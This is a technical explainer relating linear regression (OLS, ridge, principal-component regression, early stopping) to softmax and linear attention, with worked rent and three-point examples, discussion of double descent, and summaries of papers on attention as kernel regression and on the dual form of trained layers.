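When there are at least as many predictors as examples, and no example's input is a combination of the others, the smallest-norm solution passes through every training point. Its coefficients are a combination of the training inputs, X'α for some list α of N numbers. Fitting the targets exactly requires XX'α = y, so α = (XX')⁻¹y and

ŷ* = x*'X'(XX')⁻¹y.

Replacing x*' with all the training inputs X gives the hat matrix XX'(XX')⁻¹ = I. At a training input, the weight is therefore one on that example's own target and zero on all the others, so the regression reproduces each training target exactly, including any noise.

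The minimum-norm least-squares fit still predicts at new inputs by taking a weighted sum of the training targets, as Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) emphasise in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. For example, the training data might be two flats, one with a balcony and a rent of 1,000, the other with a parking space and a rent of 1,200. With columns for the intercept, balcony and parking, the inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). For a flat with both amenities, each weight is 2/3, so the predicted rent is about 1,467.

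These weights sum to 4/3 even though the model has an intercept, so raising both rents by 300 would raise this prediction by 400. The earlier proof that the weights sum to one relied on them reproducing x*, but with a pseudoinverse they reproduce only the part of x* in the span of the training inputs.

### Ridge regression and its two readings

Ridge regression makes the solution unique by adding λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives (S + λI)β = X'y. Each eigenvalue of S + λI is λ_j + λ, which is positive for any λ > 0, so the inverse always exists. The weights are

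ω_i = x*'(S + λI)⁻¹x_i.

A second formula gives the same predictions. Multiplying out both sides shows that

(X'X + λI)X' = X'XX' + λX' = X'(XX' + λI).

Multiplying by the inverse of X'X + λI on the left and of XX' + λI on the right yields

(X'X + λI)⁻¹X' = X'(XX' + λI)⁻¹.

The left side inverts a p × p matrix and the right side an N × N one, so the right side takes less computation when there are more predictors than examples. The right side also uses the inputs only through their inner products, which *Ridge Regression Learning Algorithm in Dual Variables* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1998) replaces with kernels.

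The two sides suggest two ways to write the prediction as attention:

ŷ* = Σ_i [x*'(S + λI)⁻¹x_i] y_i = Σ_i (x*'x_i) α_i, with α = (XX' + λI)⁻¹y.

In the first, the values are the targets and the similarity matrix corrects for overlap between predictors. In the second, the weights are raw inner products, and the correction has moved into the values α_i, known as dual coefficients. For the flat with both amenities and λ = 1, the two versions are:

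| Values | Balcony flat, weight × value | Parking flat, weight × value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 0.5 × 1,000 | 0.5 × 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Dual coefficients | 2 × 225 | 2 × 325 | 1,100 |

(The penalty here shrinks the intercept too, which statistical software usually avoids.)

The flats contribute 500 and 600 in the first version but 450 and 650 in the second, so there is no single answer to how much each example contributed. If the second rent rises to 1,400, only that flat's value changes in the first version. In the second version, the dual coefficients become 200 and 400, so the balcony flat's value changes even though its rent did not.

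Goulet Coulombe prefers the first version, partly because the precise role of dual coefficients "remains unclear". But they have a simple meaning. Rearranging (XX' + λI)α = y gives

α_i = (y_i − ŷ_i)/λ,

so each dual coefficient is the example's residual divided by the penalty. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues had derived the same link to residuals in their work on forecasting. The fitted rents above are 775 and 875, which leaves residuals of 225 and 325. The second version resembles Irie and colleagues' attention form of gradient descent, where the values were also error signals.

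The residual formula fails for OLS when there are more examples than predictors. The residuals generally do not shrink to zero as λ does, so the dual coefficients grow without limit even though the prediction converges. The version that uses the targets as values avoids this problem if S is invertible.

At the other extreme, a very large λ makes (S + λI)⁻¹ close to I/λ, so the prediction is close to that of linear attention scaled by 1/λ. Ridge regression therefore covers the range between linear attention and least squares. *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) shows what happens to repeated information in this range. If m examples share the same input of length one and the same target v, and the other inputs are perpendicular to it, linear attention returns mv at that input and ridge returns mv/(m + λ). With λ = 1, ridge returns 0.5v for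 one copy, 0.75v for three and 0.9v for nine.

Yang and colleagues use this property to summarise blocks of tokens. They fit a ridge regression to each block and keep the coefficients as its summary. A language model then uses the summaries to choose which distant blocks to read. Yang and colleagues solve the N × N form because each block has fewer tokens than a token's vector has entries. In models with a billion parameters, these summaries gave an average accuracy of 80.0% at finding items hidden in long texts, compared with 73.5% for summaries made by attention-weighted averaging.

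### Three rescalings of the same eigenvectors

Principal-component regression deals with singular data by discarding directions. It keeps the L eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues and runs OLS on the inputs' coordinates along them. Goulet Coulombe puts it in the same form as OLS and ridge, with Ω = UDU' and only the diagonal matrix D changing:

- OLS: D_j = 1/λ_j
- Ridge: D_j = 1/(λ_j + λ)
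- Principal-component regression: D_j = 1/λ_j for the L largest eigenvalues, and 0 for the rest

The pseudoinverse is the case in which L equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

In the earlier rent data, floor area and number of rooms had a correlation of 0.9, and S had eigenvalues 1.9N and 0.1N. The similarity weights between two identical flats, each one standard deviation from the average on both predictors, are:

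| Method | Large flats with many rooms | Large flats with few rooms |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.05/N | 20/N |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1N | 1/N | 10/N |
| Principal components, L = 1 | 1.05/N | 0 |

Ridge halves the large weight and barely changes the small one. Principal-component regression drops the contrast between area and rooms, which is a mistake if rent depends on it. S contains no information about whether it does. Curth and colleagues cite John Tukey's view that high-variance directions are likely to matter more unless nature is "downright mean".

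Goulet Coulombe also warns that calling this a low-rank approximation can mislead. The best rank-L approximation of S⁻¹ keeps its largest eigenvalues, which correspond to the low-variance directions that principal-component regression discards, so S must be truncated before it is inverted. An attention head whose keys have fewer than p entries also has a low-rank Ω, but its directions are learned in training and need not be those with the most variance.

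### Nearly singular data

Exact singularity is easy to detect. Near-singularity is more dangerous, because S⁻¹ exists and the formula returns an answer without complaint.

Change the second training input in the first example from (2, 2) to (2, 2.1). S now has an inverse, with eigenvalues of about 10.4 and 0.001. At (1, −1) the OLS weights jump from 0 and 0 to 41 and −20. They must reproduce the new input exactly, and two inputs that point in almost the same direction can produce (1, −1) only as the difference between large multiples:

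41 × (1, 1) − 20 × (2, 2.1) = (1, −1).

With targets 2 and 4, the prediction is 2. An error of 0.1 that raises the second target to 4.1 changes the prediction to 0.

If the targets contain uncorrelated noise with variance σ², the earlier formula for the noise variance of a prediction becomes

σ²Σ_i ω_i² = σ²Σ_j (u_j'x*)²/λ_j.

The noise in the prediction is large when the new input has a sizeable component along an eigenvector with a tiny eigenvalue. At (1, −1) the variance is (41² + 20²)σ² = 2,081σ², so the standard deviation of this noise is about 46 times that of the noise in each target.

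For ridge regression, each term becomes λ_j(u_j'x*)²/(λ_j + λ)². The factor λ_j/(λ_j + λ)² is at most 1/(4λ), however small λ_j is, so the penalty bounds the noise variance. With λ = 0.1, the weights at (1, −1) shrink to 0.39 and −0.20, and the noise variance falls to 0.19σ².

Ridge, however, introduces bias. If the true coefficients are (2, 0) and the targets contain no noise, OLS correctly predicts 2 at (1, −1), whereas ridge predicts −0.02. Ridge in effect returns to the smallest-norm default in a direction about which the data provide very little information.

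### The error peak near N = p

Near-singularity is typical when the number of examples is close to the number of predictors. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, holds p at 1,000 and adds examples, much as a prompt grows. The predictors are independent with variance one, the squared coefficients sum to one, and the noise variance is 0.01. For large p, the average squared error of the smallest-norm solution, not counting the noise in the new target, is approximately

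(1 − N/p) + 0.01N/(p − N) when N < p, and 0.01p/(N − p) when N > p.

The first term is the part of the coefficients that lies outside the span of the examples. The other terms are amplified noise. The table also lists the corresponding values for ridge with λ = 10, the best penalty for this problem.

| Examples | Smallest-norm or OLS | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
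| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Going from 900 to 990 examples makes the error of unpenalised regression five times as large, at which point it does no better than always predicting zero. The formulas diverge at N = p.

Nakkiran explains the peak by what one more example adds. With 999 examples already in the data, a new input has an average squared length of 1,000, but only about 1 of that lies outside their span. The regression estimates the last direction from this small component, so it divides the noise by a very small number. The noise is amplified less when N is far above p, because many examples cover every direction, or far below p, because the solution has enough freedom to fit the noise with small coefficients.

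The peak also appears when N is fixed and p grows. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that the smallest singular value of X, which is the square root of the smallest relevant eigenvalue, never rises as predictors are added until p = N and never falls after that. Machine learning researchers call the resulting fall, rise and second fall in error double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades and shows it in a linear model, although researchers often treat it as a puzzle about neural networks.

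Curth and colleagues dispute that the peak is tied to N = p. They argue that once p exceeds N, extra predictors no longer add fitted dimensions, because the regression still uses N principal components and the new predictors only improve them. When they fixed the number of components at other values before adding predictors, they could move the peak or remove it. This is compatible with Nakkiran's account, because the smallest-norm solution uses every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, however small, and dropping the directions with the smallest eigenvalues removes the source of the noise.

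A well-chosen ridge penalty does the same more gradually. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many examples and uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, the best ridge penalty always beats the smallest-norm solution. With other data, the best penalty can shrink to zero, for example when the coefficients line up with the highest-variance directions and there are far more predictors than examples.

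### Stopping early

Gradient descent that stops before it converges also limits the noise. After k steps from zero, its similarity matrix has the same eigenvectors as the others, with

D_j = [1 − (1 − ηλ_j/N)^k]/λ_j.

For a tiny eigenvalue λ_j, the factor after k gradient descent steps with step size η is about kη/N, compared with 1/λ_j for OLS and about 1/λ for ridge with penalty λ. Stopping after k steps therefore acts roughly like a ridge penalty of N/(kη).

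Early-stopped gradient descent matches ridge regression only approximately. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares the two methods for infinitely small steps. In a direction whose eigenvalue equals the matching ridge penalty, ridge keeps 50% of the OLS coefficient and gradient descent keeps 63%. When the eigenvalue is a tenth of the penalty, they keep 9.1% and 9.5%, and when it is ten times the penalty, they keep 91% and more than 99.9%. Even so, the paper proves that, for any predictors, gradient descent's average squared error in the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with the matching penalty. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) obtains ridge exactly, but only by giving each eigenvector its own stopping time, which it does not recommend as a practical method.

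This changes how to judge a transformer with a limited number of gradient-step layers. In the earlier example, ten layers left 35% of the error in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1. That remaining error is a defect if the targets are exact, but when they are noisy, the full least-squares answer is least reliable in the directions where the most error remains, so a shallower network can predict better than a deeper one.

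Early stopping may also help explain why double descent rarely appears in practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size. But those measurements concern the training of a model's weights, and do not show whether its predictions get worse when the number of examples in a prompt approaches the number of predictors.

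## What softmax changes

The methods described so far fit one linear function to all the examples. Softmax attention also solves a least-squares problem, but it fits a separate constant for each query.

### A constant for each query

Suppose a single number c has to stand in for all the targets, and the squared error on example i counts with a positive weight κ_i. The best c minimises

Σ_i κ_i (y_i − c)².

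Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ_i κ_i (y_i − c) = 0, and so

c = Σ_i κ_i y_i / Σ_i κ_i.

With κ_i = exp(q'k_i/√d_k) and the targets as values, this is the formula for softmax attention. OLS instead weights every squared error equally.

Nadaraya and Watson proposed this kind of weighted average in 1964. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the Nadaraya-Watson estimator had no free parameters, whereas attention learns how to weight the examples. A layer with several heads computes several such averages in parallel, and *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) analyses it as an ensemble of these estimators.

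Kernel smoothers usually base their weights on distance, while attention uses inner products. Leaving out the scaling by √d_k, the two are related by

exp(q'k_i) = exp(‖q‖²/2) · exp(‖k_i‖²/2) · exp(−‖q − k_i‖²/2).

The first factor is the same for every example, so it cancels. The last is the Gaussian kernel, which is largest for the key nearest the query. The middle factor is larger for longer keys and can outweigh the last. In the three-point example (inputs 1, 2 and 3, targets 1, 2 and 4), with the raw inputs as queries and keys, a query of 2 puts 87% of the weight on the input 3 and only 12% on the input 2. The Gaussian kernel alone would put 45% on the input 2 and 27% on each of its neighbours.

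If all the keys have the same length, the middle factor cancels too. Wang and colleagues argue that this justifies scaling queries and keys to length one, which engineers already did because it stabilises the training of large transformers. The kernel's bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance, is then the square root of the softmax temperature (the number that divides the scores), according to *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026). For unit-length queries and keys with 128 entries, the usual temperature of √128 would make the largest weight at most 1.2 times the smallest. A layer that normalises them therefore needs an extra scale factor to give one key much more weight than the others.

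### No extrapolation

Because softmax weights are positive and sum to one, the output for any query lies between the smallest and largest targets. For the three points, the output cannot exceed the largest target, 4, whereas OLS predicts 5.33 at input 4 by using a negative weight.

Softmax attention can also fail to fit a straight line within the range of the training inputs. If the inputs 1, 2 and 3 had targets 1, 2 and 3, the Gaussian kernel would correctly predict 2 at input 2, where the errors from the two neighbours cancel. At input 3 it would predict about 2.5 instead of 3, because both other examples lie on the same side. Statisticians call this error boundary bias.

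On the other hand, softmax's positive weights limit noise. Because the weights sum to one, their squares sum to at most one. So if the noise in the targets is uncorrelated and has equal variance, the noise variance of the output never exceeds that of a single target. OLS has no such limit, as the nearly singular example showed.

### Signs from several heads

The bound applies to the output of one head. A transformer then multiplies each head's output by a learned matrix, whose entries can be negative, so one head can be subtracted from another. Three softmax heads are enough to reproduce the OLS prediction at the input 4:

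| Scores of the inputs 1, 2, 3 | Weights | Head output | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/3 | 1 | 7/3 |
| ln 2, 2 ln 2, 3 ln 2 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 3 | 7/3 | 7 |
| −ln 2, −2 ln 2, −3 ln 2 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 12/7 | −7/3 | −4 |
| Sum | | | | 16/3 |

The combined weights are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, exactly those of OLS.

More generally, let two heads have opposite scores εs_i and −εs_i, where ε is small. Since exp(εs_i) is approximately 1 + εs_i, the first head's weights are approximately (1/N)(1 + ε(s_i − s̄)), where s̄ is the mean score. Subtracting the second head leaves

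(2ε/N)(s_i − s̄).

Dividing by 2ε gives linear attention with centred scores. The approximation fails when a large query makes the scores large. If the scores in the table grow in proportion to the query, the three heads give about 9.3 at an input of 400, where OLS predicts 599. With fixed multipliers, the output stays within some multiple of the targets' range.

### Fitting a local line

Another way to restore extrapolation is to keep the query-dependent weights but fit a line instead of a constant:

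minimise Σ_i κ_i (y_i − b − w'(x_i − x*))² + λ‖w‖² over b and w.

The prediction at x* is b. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a generalisation of softmax attention but considered it impractical for long sequences. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, worked out a more efficient algorithm. The prediction is again a weighted sum of the targets, with weights proportional to

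κ_i (1 − (x_i − x*)'ρ), where ρ = (Σ_j κ_j z_j z_j' + λI)⁻¹ Σ_j κ_j z_j and z_j = x_j − x*.

The factor in parentheses corrects for examples that lie mostly on one side of the query, and it can be negative. With a Gaussian kernel and no penalty, the weights at the input 4 are −0.15, −0.70 and 1.85. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Prediction at 2 | At 4 | At 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, raw inner products | 3.72 | 3.96 | 4 |
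| Gaussian kernel, local constant | 2.27 | 3.60 | 4 |
| Gaussian kernel, local line | 2.27 | 5.85 | 798 |
| OLS | 2.33 | 5.33 | 599 |

A very large penalty λ forces the slope to zero and turns the local line back into a local constant. Without a penalty, a very wide kernel weights all the examples equally and gives OLS with an intercept.

Zuo and colleagues compare how fast the average squared error falls as the number of examples n grows. If the true function is not linear, the error of a global linear fit never goes to zero. For inputs with d entries, they give a rate of n^(−3/(d+3)) for a local constant fit with boundary bias and n^(−4/(d+4)) for a local linear fit. At these rates, halving the error when d = 1 takes about 2.5 times as many examples with the constant fit and 2.4 times as many with the linear fit. When d = 64, it takes about 5 million and 131,000 times as many, respectively,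 so adding examples is not a practical way to reduce the error of either local fit when d is large.

Zuo and colleagues generated sequences of 1,024 key-value pairs, divided into equal segments, with the linear relationship between keys and values changing from one segment to the next. MesaNet, which fits one regression to all the pairs, had the lowest error in the first segment. In later segments, local linear attention did best, while softmax attention did not improve as more pairs from the current segment arrived. The design suits local methods because each segment's keys came from a separate region, so nearby keys were also the relevant ones. On a task that required following a series of swaps, local linear attention only matched softmax attention.

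Local linear attention takes much more computation than softmax attention because it uses a separate matrix and linear system for each query. Zuo and colleagues had not yet tested it in a large language model.

### When softmax becomes linear

For some data, a long enough prompt removes the difference between softmax and linear attention. Let the keys and values be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, let Σ_k be the covariance matrix of the keys, and absorb the scaling by √d_k into the query. As the number of independent examples grows, the sums in the softmax formula approach expectations, and the output approaches

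E[v exp(q'k)] / E[exp(q'k)].

Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, v = Bk + e, where B = Cov(v, k)Σ_k⁻¹ and the remainder e has mean zero and is independent of k. The remainder drops out, which leaves B times the exponentially weighted mean of the keys. For Gaussian keys,

E[exp(q'k)] = exp(q'Σ_k q/2).

Differentiating both sides with respect to q gives E[k exp(q'k)] = Σ_k q exp(q'Σ_k q/2), so the weighted mean of the keys is Σ_k q. The output is therefore

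BΣ_k q = Cov(v, k)q.

Exponential weighting shifts a Gaussian distribution by Σ_k q without changing its shape, so softmax attention approaches Cov(v, k)q as N grows. Linear attention divided by N, (1/N)Σ_i v_i k_i'q, has the same limit. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses this argument to extend a result about linear attention to softmax.

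The limit still differs from OLS. With the inputs as keys and the targets as values, OLS on a long prompt predicts Cov(y, x)Σ_k⁻¹x*, so attention matches it only if the query is Σ_k⁻¹x*. As with a single linear layer, fixed weights can provide Σ_k⁻¹ only if the key covariance Σ_k is the same in every prompt.

### How long a prompt has to be

With an infinite prompt, an average of the targets can follow a straight line without limit, because a Gaussian distribution has no largest value and the prompt therefore contains examples on both sides of any query. A finite prompt has no examples beyond its largest and smallest inputs. Suppose the inputs have variance one, y = 2x and the query is 3. An infinite prompt would give 6, but the largest of 100 inputs is typically about 2.5, so the output of softmax attention cannot exceed about 5.

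A useful measure is the effective number of examples, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. For Gaussian keys and a long prompt, it is about

N exp(−q'Σ_k q).

At a query of 1 this is 37% of the examples, and at a query of 3 it is about one in 8,100.

Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, bound the error for finite prompts. Their tokens are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than in some Gaussian distribution. The expected squared gap between a softmax layer's output and its infinite-prompt limit then shrinks at least as fast as

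ln(N)/N^(c/σ²),

where σ measures the spread of the tokens and c depends on the layer's weights and the number of dimensions. The exponent can be small, so convergence may be slow.

Boursier and Boyer also prove that gradient flow from a suitable starting point brings a softmax layer's error as close to zero as desired if the prompts are long enough. The theorem covers noiseless linear regression prompts whose Gaussian inputs share one invertible covariance matrix, and it does not specify the required length. In their experiments with five predictors and noisy targets, linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention at every prompt length, though the gap narrowed as the prompts got longer.

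Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, relax two of the assumptions. They allow tokens to depend on one another, as long as the dependence fades with distance, and they allow the tokens' distribution to be elliptical (a linear transformation of a distribution that is the same in every direction). They prove that the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/N if the variance of the scores is at most one. For Gaussian keys, that condition means the effective share of examples is at least 37%.

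For general elliptical data, the limit in Xu and Fang's theorem is a linear function of the current token multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the query, although they describe the limit as linear. If the keys lie on a sphere, their weighted mean cannot lie outside it, so the factor has to shrink as the query grows. In that case, the output matches a linear function of the token only in direction.

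### Data in clusters

For other distributions, the limit can be written as a series in q that starts with

E[v] + Cov(v, k)q

and continues with higher powers. Gaussian data are special because all the higher terms vanish.

*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) gives the formula that replaces the linear one when the tokens form several Gaussian clusters. If all the clusters have the same covariance matrix, the output is a linear function of the query plus a weighted average of the cluster means, with weights that depend on the query.

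Suppose half the flats in a long prompt are in the city centre, with keys distributed around 2, and half in the suburbs, with keys around −2. The keys in each group have variance one. Rents are 100 above the overall average in the centre and 100 below it in the suburbs, with no relationship between key and rent within either group. Softmax attention returns 100 tanh(2q), while linear attention returns 200q. At q = 1 they give 96 and 200, and at q = 3 they give 100 and 600. Softmax attention in effect returns the average of the group that matches the query, which a linear function cannot do.

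Gabet and colleagues prove that this ability matters for removing noise from clustered data. The best method shrinks each observation towards its cluster's mean, so it must identify that cluster. Two softmax heads can do this exactly, and no number of linear heads can match them.

### Attention Regression

Goulet Coulombe tested softmax attention as a regression method. The Attention Regression model adds up five softmax heads,

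ŷ* = Σ_m α_m Σ_i softmax_i(x*'Ω_m x_i) y_i,

and fits the similarity matrices Ω_m and multipliers α_m to a single dataset by minimising the squared error plus a penalty. Nothing in the formula requires the multipliers to be positive, so the model can produce negative weights.

The simulations used six functions of five predictors, four sample sizes from 500 to 5,000, and four noise levels, giving 96 conditions, each repeated ten times. The measure was R², the share of the variance in new targets that the predictions explain. Noise alone limits the average R² to about 0.56. The table shows the average R² overall and for three of the functions.

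| Function | OLS | Attention Regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Linear | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Friedman 1, with interactions | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Radial, depends on distance from a centre | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Attention Regression beats OLS overall because five of the six functions are nonlinear. When the true function is linear, OLS reaches the highest achievable R², but Attention Regression falls short. More data made its results worse, with R² at the lowest noise level falling from 0.73 with 500 examples to 0.57 with 5,000. Several heads with small scores could have approximated the linear function, so the problem is probably the optimisation.

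These results show that softmax attention can be a good nonlinear regression method when its similarity matrices are fitted to the data. They are not evidence that attention performs OLS, since the model did well where OLS failed but didn't match OLS when OLS was optimal. The procedure was also flawed, because the code refitted the model with a smaller penalty and kept the new fit whenever R² on the test data fell below 0.1. This may have inflated Attention Regression's scores in the hardest conditions.

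### Replacing attention with a polynomial regression

In the other experiment, Goulet Coulombe replaced attention with regression inside the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. The replacement, called the Regression Block, computes squares and pairwise products of the token entries, compresses them to 200 principal components and applies a trained linear map. It keeps the usual residual connections, layer normalisation and feed-forward layer. The model has one block and about 30,000 parameters, while the FT-Transformer has three blocks and about 102,000 parameters.

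On eight standard datasets with at most 5,000 rows each, the Regression Block always had the higher average R², but six of the eight margins were within the variation between random splits. The average gain was 0.007. A pooled test gave p = 0.009, but it treats 40 comparisons as independent even though the splits of each dataset reuse the same rows. With the full datasets, the Regression Block led on six of the eight, by 0.003 on average.

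The experiment shows that polynomial regression can replace attention on small tables, but it does not show that attention was performing regression. The OLS identity expresses a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples, whereas the tokens in an FT-Transformer are the columns of a single row. Its attention might combine the floor area, age and location of one flat, for example, but it never compares that flat with others.

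Goulet Coulombe also suggests that the results show the benefit of giving up positive weights. The paper's own ablations, which change one component at a time, point to a different explanation:

| Model | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Regression Block | 0.786 |
| FT-Transformer, three blocks | 0.779 |
| One block with softmax attention | 0.669 |
| Regression Block without squares and products | 0.572 |

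The regression's advantage over softmax attention came from its polynomial terms, the squares and products. Without them, it did worse than softmax attention in the same one-block design, even though its coefficients could still be negative.

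## Nonlinear predictors and trained neural networks

### Fixed features

A regression on squares and products of the predictors is nonlinear in its inputs but still linear in its coefficients, so the OLS identity carries over unchanged. Let φ(x) be a list of features computed from x by a rule that ignores the targets, and let Φ be the matrix with rows φ(x_1), ..., φ(x_N). If Φ'Φ has an inverse, the least-squares prediction is

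ŷ* = Σ_i ω_i y_i, with ω_i = φ(x*)'(Φ'Φ)⁻¹φ(x_i).

In the three-point example (inputs 1, 2 and 3, targets 1, 2 and 4), let φ(x) = (1, x, x²). The weights at the input 4 are 1, −3 and 3, and the prediction is 1 − 6 + 12 = 7, compared with 5.33 for the straight line. The weighted sum of the training features equals the new input's features in all three components. For the square, 1 × 1 − 3 × 4 + 3 × 9 = 16. The extra flexibility makes the prediction more sensitive to noise, since the squared weights sum to 19, compared with 7/3 for the straight line.

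The number of features can grow quickly. With 150 predictors, there are 11,476 features of degree two or less, including the constant. Kernel ridge regression avoids computing them, because ridge predictions need only inner products between examples. Write k(x, z) = φ(x)'φ(z) for the inner product of two feature lists, K for the N × N matrix of these products among the training examples, and k* for their products with the new input. The list of weights on the targets is then

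ω = (K + λI)⁻¹k*.

For instance, k(x, z) = (1 + x'z)² is the inner product of the feature vectors of x and z, which contain all terms up to degree two, some of them multiplied by √2. For the three points, K has rows (4, 9, 16), (9, 25, 49) and (16, 49, 100), and k* is (25, 81, 169). With λ = 0 the weights are again 1, −3 and 3. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, yet the calculation still needs only an N × N matrix. Softmax attention also compares inputs with a kernel, but it divides by the sum of the kernel values instead of inverting K.

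### Features chosen with the targets

A neural network for regression usually ends in a linear layer. Its prediction is φ_θ(x)'β, where φ_θ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer and θ denotes the weights that produce it. If β is the least-squares fit to the training targets, the formula for fixed features applies to this last layer. Training may not produce that fit, because it may stop early or minimise a different loss, but we can refit the last layer afterwards.

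However, θ was trained to fit the same targets, so the similarity weights depend on those targets. For example, suppose a model has two candidate features, x and 2^x, fits each separately with an intercept, and keeps whichever fits better.

| Targets | Chosen feature | Weights | Prediction at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2^x | −9/7, −1/14, 33/14 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | x | −2/3, 1/3, 4/3 | 4 |

Each row is an exact weighted sum of the targets. But when the third target falls from 4 to 3, the first row's weights give a prediction of 8 − 33/14, or about 5.64, while the refitted model predicts 4.

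The same test works on any model: change one target, refit everything, and see whether the weights move. In a network whose features vary smoothly with the targets, the effect of a small change in y_i is

∂ŷ*/∂y_i = ω_i + Σ_j y_j ∂ω_j/∂y_i.

The first term is the effect with the features held fixed, and the sum is the effect of the features changing. The sum is zero for OLS and for fixed features. Both training runs should start from the same initial weights and use the examples in the same order, since a different random seed can also change the weights.

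Goulet Coulombe's Attention Regression would also fail this test, because it fits its similarity matrices to the targets. Kernel ridge regression would fail too if the analyst used the targets to choose the kernel's width.

### The dual form of a trained layer

Gradient descent gives rise to another weighted sum, which does not require a least-squares fit. When a linear layer with weight matrix W receives a training input x_t, a gradient step adds e_t x_t' to W. Here e_t is the layer's error signal, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by the learning rate. After T such updates, starting from W_0, the output for a new input x is

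Wx = W_0x + Σ_t (x_t'x) e_t.

Irie and colleagues call this attention form of gradient descent the dual form. Its keys are past inputs and its values are error signals. Ren and Liu (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* that "dual" refers to two ways of writing the same computation, not to the dual problems of optimisation theory. The formula is exact for every linear layer trained by gradient descent, whatever nonlinear functions surround it.

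The sum has one term for every time an example appears in training. In the earlier two-point example (inputs 1 and 2, targets 2 and 3, no intercept), take steps of size 0.1 on half the sum of squared errors, starting from zero. The first step stores the values 0.2 and 0.3. The coefficient is then 0.8, the remaining errors are 1.2 and 1.4, and the second step stores 0.12 and 0.14. The prediction at 3 is

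3 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.12 + 6 × 0.14 = 3.6.

With more steps, the prediction converges to the OLS value of 4.8, but the contributions of the two examples keep changing. The errors at the OLS solution are still 0.4 and −0.2, so each further step raises the first example's contribution by 0.12 and lowers the second's by the same amount. Each example's contribution therefore depends on how long training continued after the prediction stopped changing.

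In hidden layers, the keys are also out of date, because the lower layers computed each x_t with their weights at training step t but compute the query with their final weights.

Irie and colleagues trained a network with three linear layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained it for 3,000 updates with 128 images each, so each layer's sum has 384,000 terms. For every test image, they added up the attention weights on the training images of each class and checked which class had the largest total.

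| Linear layer | Network right: class matches its answer | Network wrong: class matches its answer | Network wrong: class matches the true digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

Since there are ten classes, the weights are informative about the network's answer, including its mistakes. But these totals leave out the error signals, and an image with a large weight contributes nothing if its error signal was zero. When Irie and colleagues multiplied the weights by the size of the error signals, they found no consistent pattern.

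They also trained a network on the digits and then on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures with the same ten output labels. Accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%. The dual form still contains every term from the digit training, and deleting the later terms would restore the earlier network exactly. The network classified one digit 1 as a 3, and in its last layer the largest total weight was on pictures of dresses, which also have the label 3.

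The text experiment used a small recurrent network trained on Wikipedia articles. At the word "principal" in "Her principal role", from an article about a warship, the largest weights were on similar phrases in other articles about warships, such as "Her main battery guns". A phrase with the same structure in an article about the singer Nina Simone was not among the top matches. These are a few selected examples, and the experiment did not measure how often such matches occur.

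Storage limits the method to small models. Irie and colleagues estimate that a single self-attention layer of GPT-3 would need 14 petabytes of storage, because the model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Someone able to reproduce the training run could avoid this storage by repeating the run and recomputing the inputs.

### From one layer to the whole network

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a similar sum for an entire network. Let f(x) be the network's output, w the list of all its weights, and

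K_t(x, z) = ∇_w f(x)·∇_w f(z)

the tangent kernel at time t. It is large when the same small change in the weights would move the outputs at x and z in the same direction. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i ℓ_i(t) K_t(x, x_i),

where ℓ_i is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output f(x_i). For half the squared error, it is f(x_i) − y_i. Adding up these changes over training yields

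f_final(x) = f_initial(x) − Σ_i ∫ ℓ_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt.

For a linear model, K_t(x, x_i) is just x'x_i, and the formula reduces to the dual form for very small steps.

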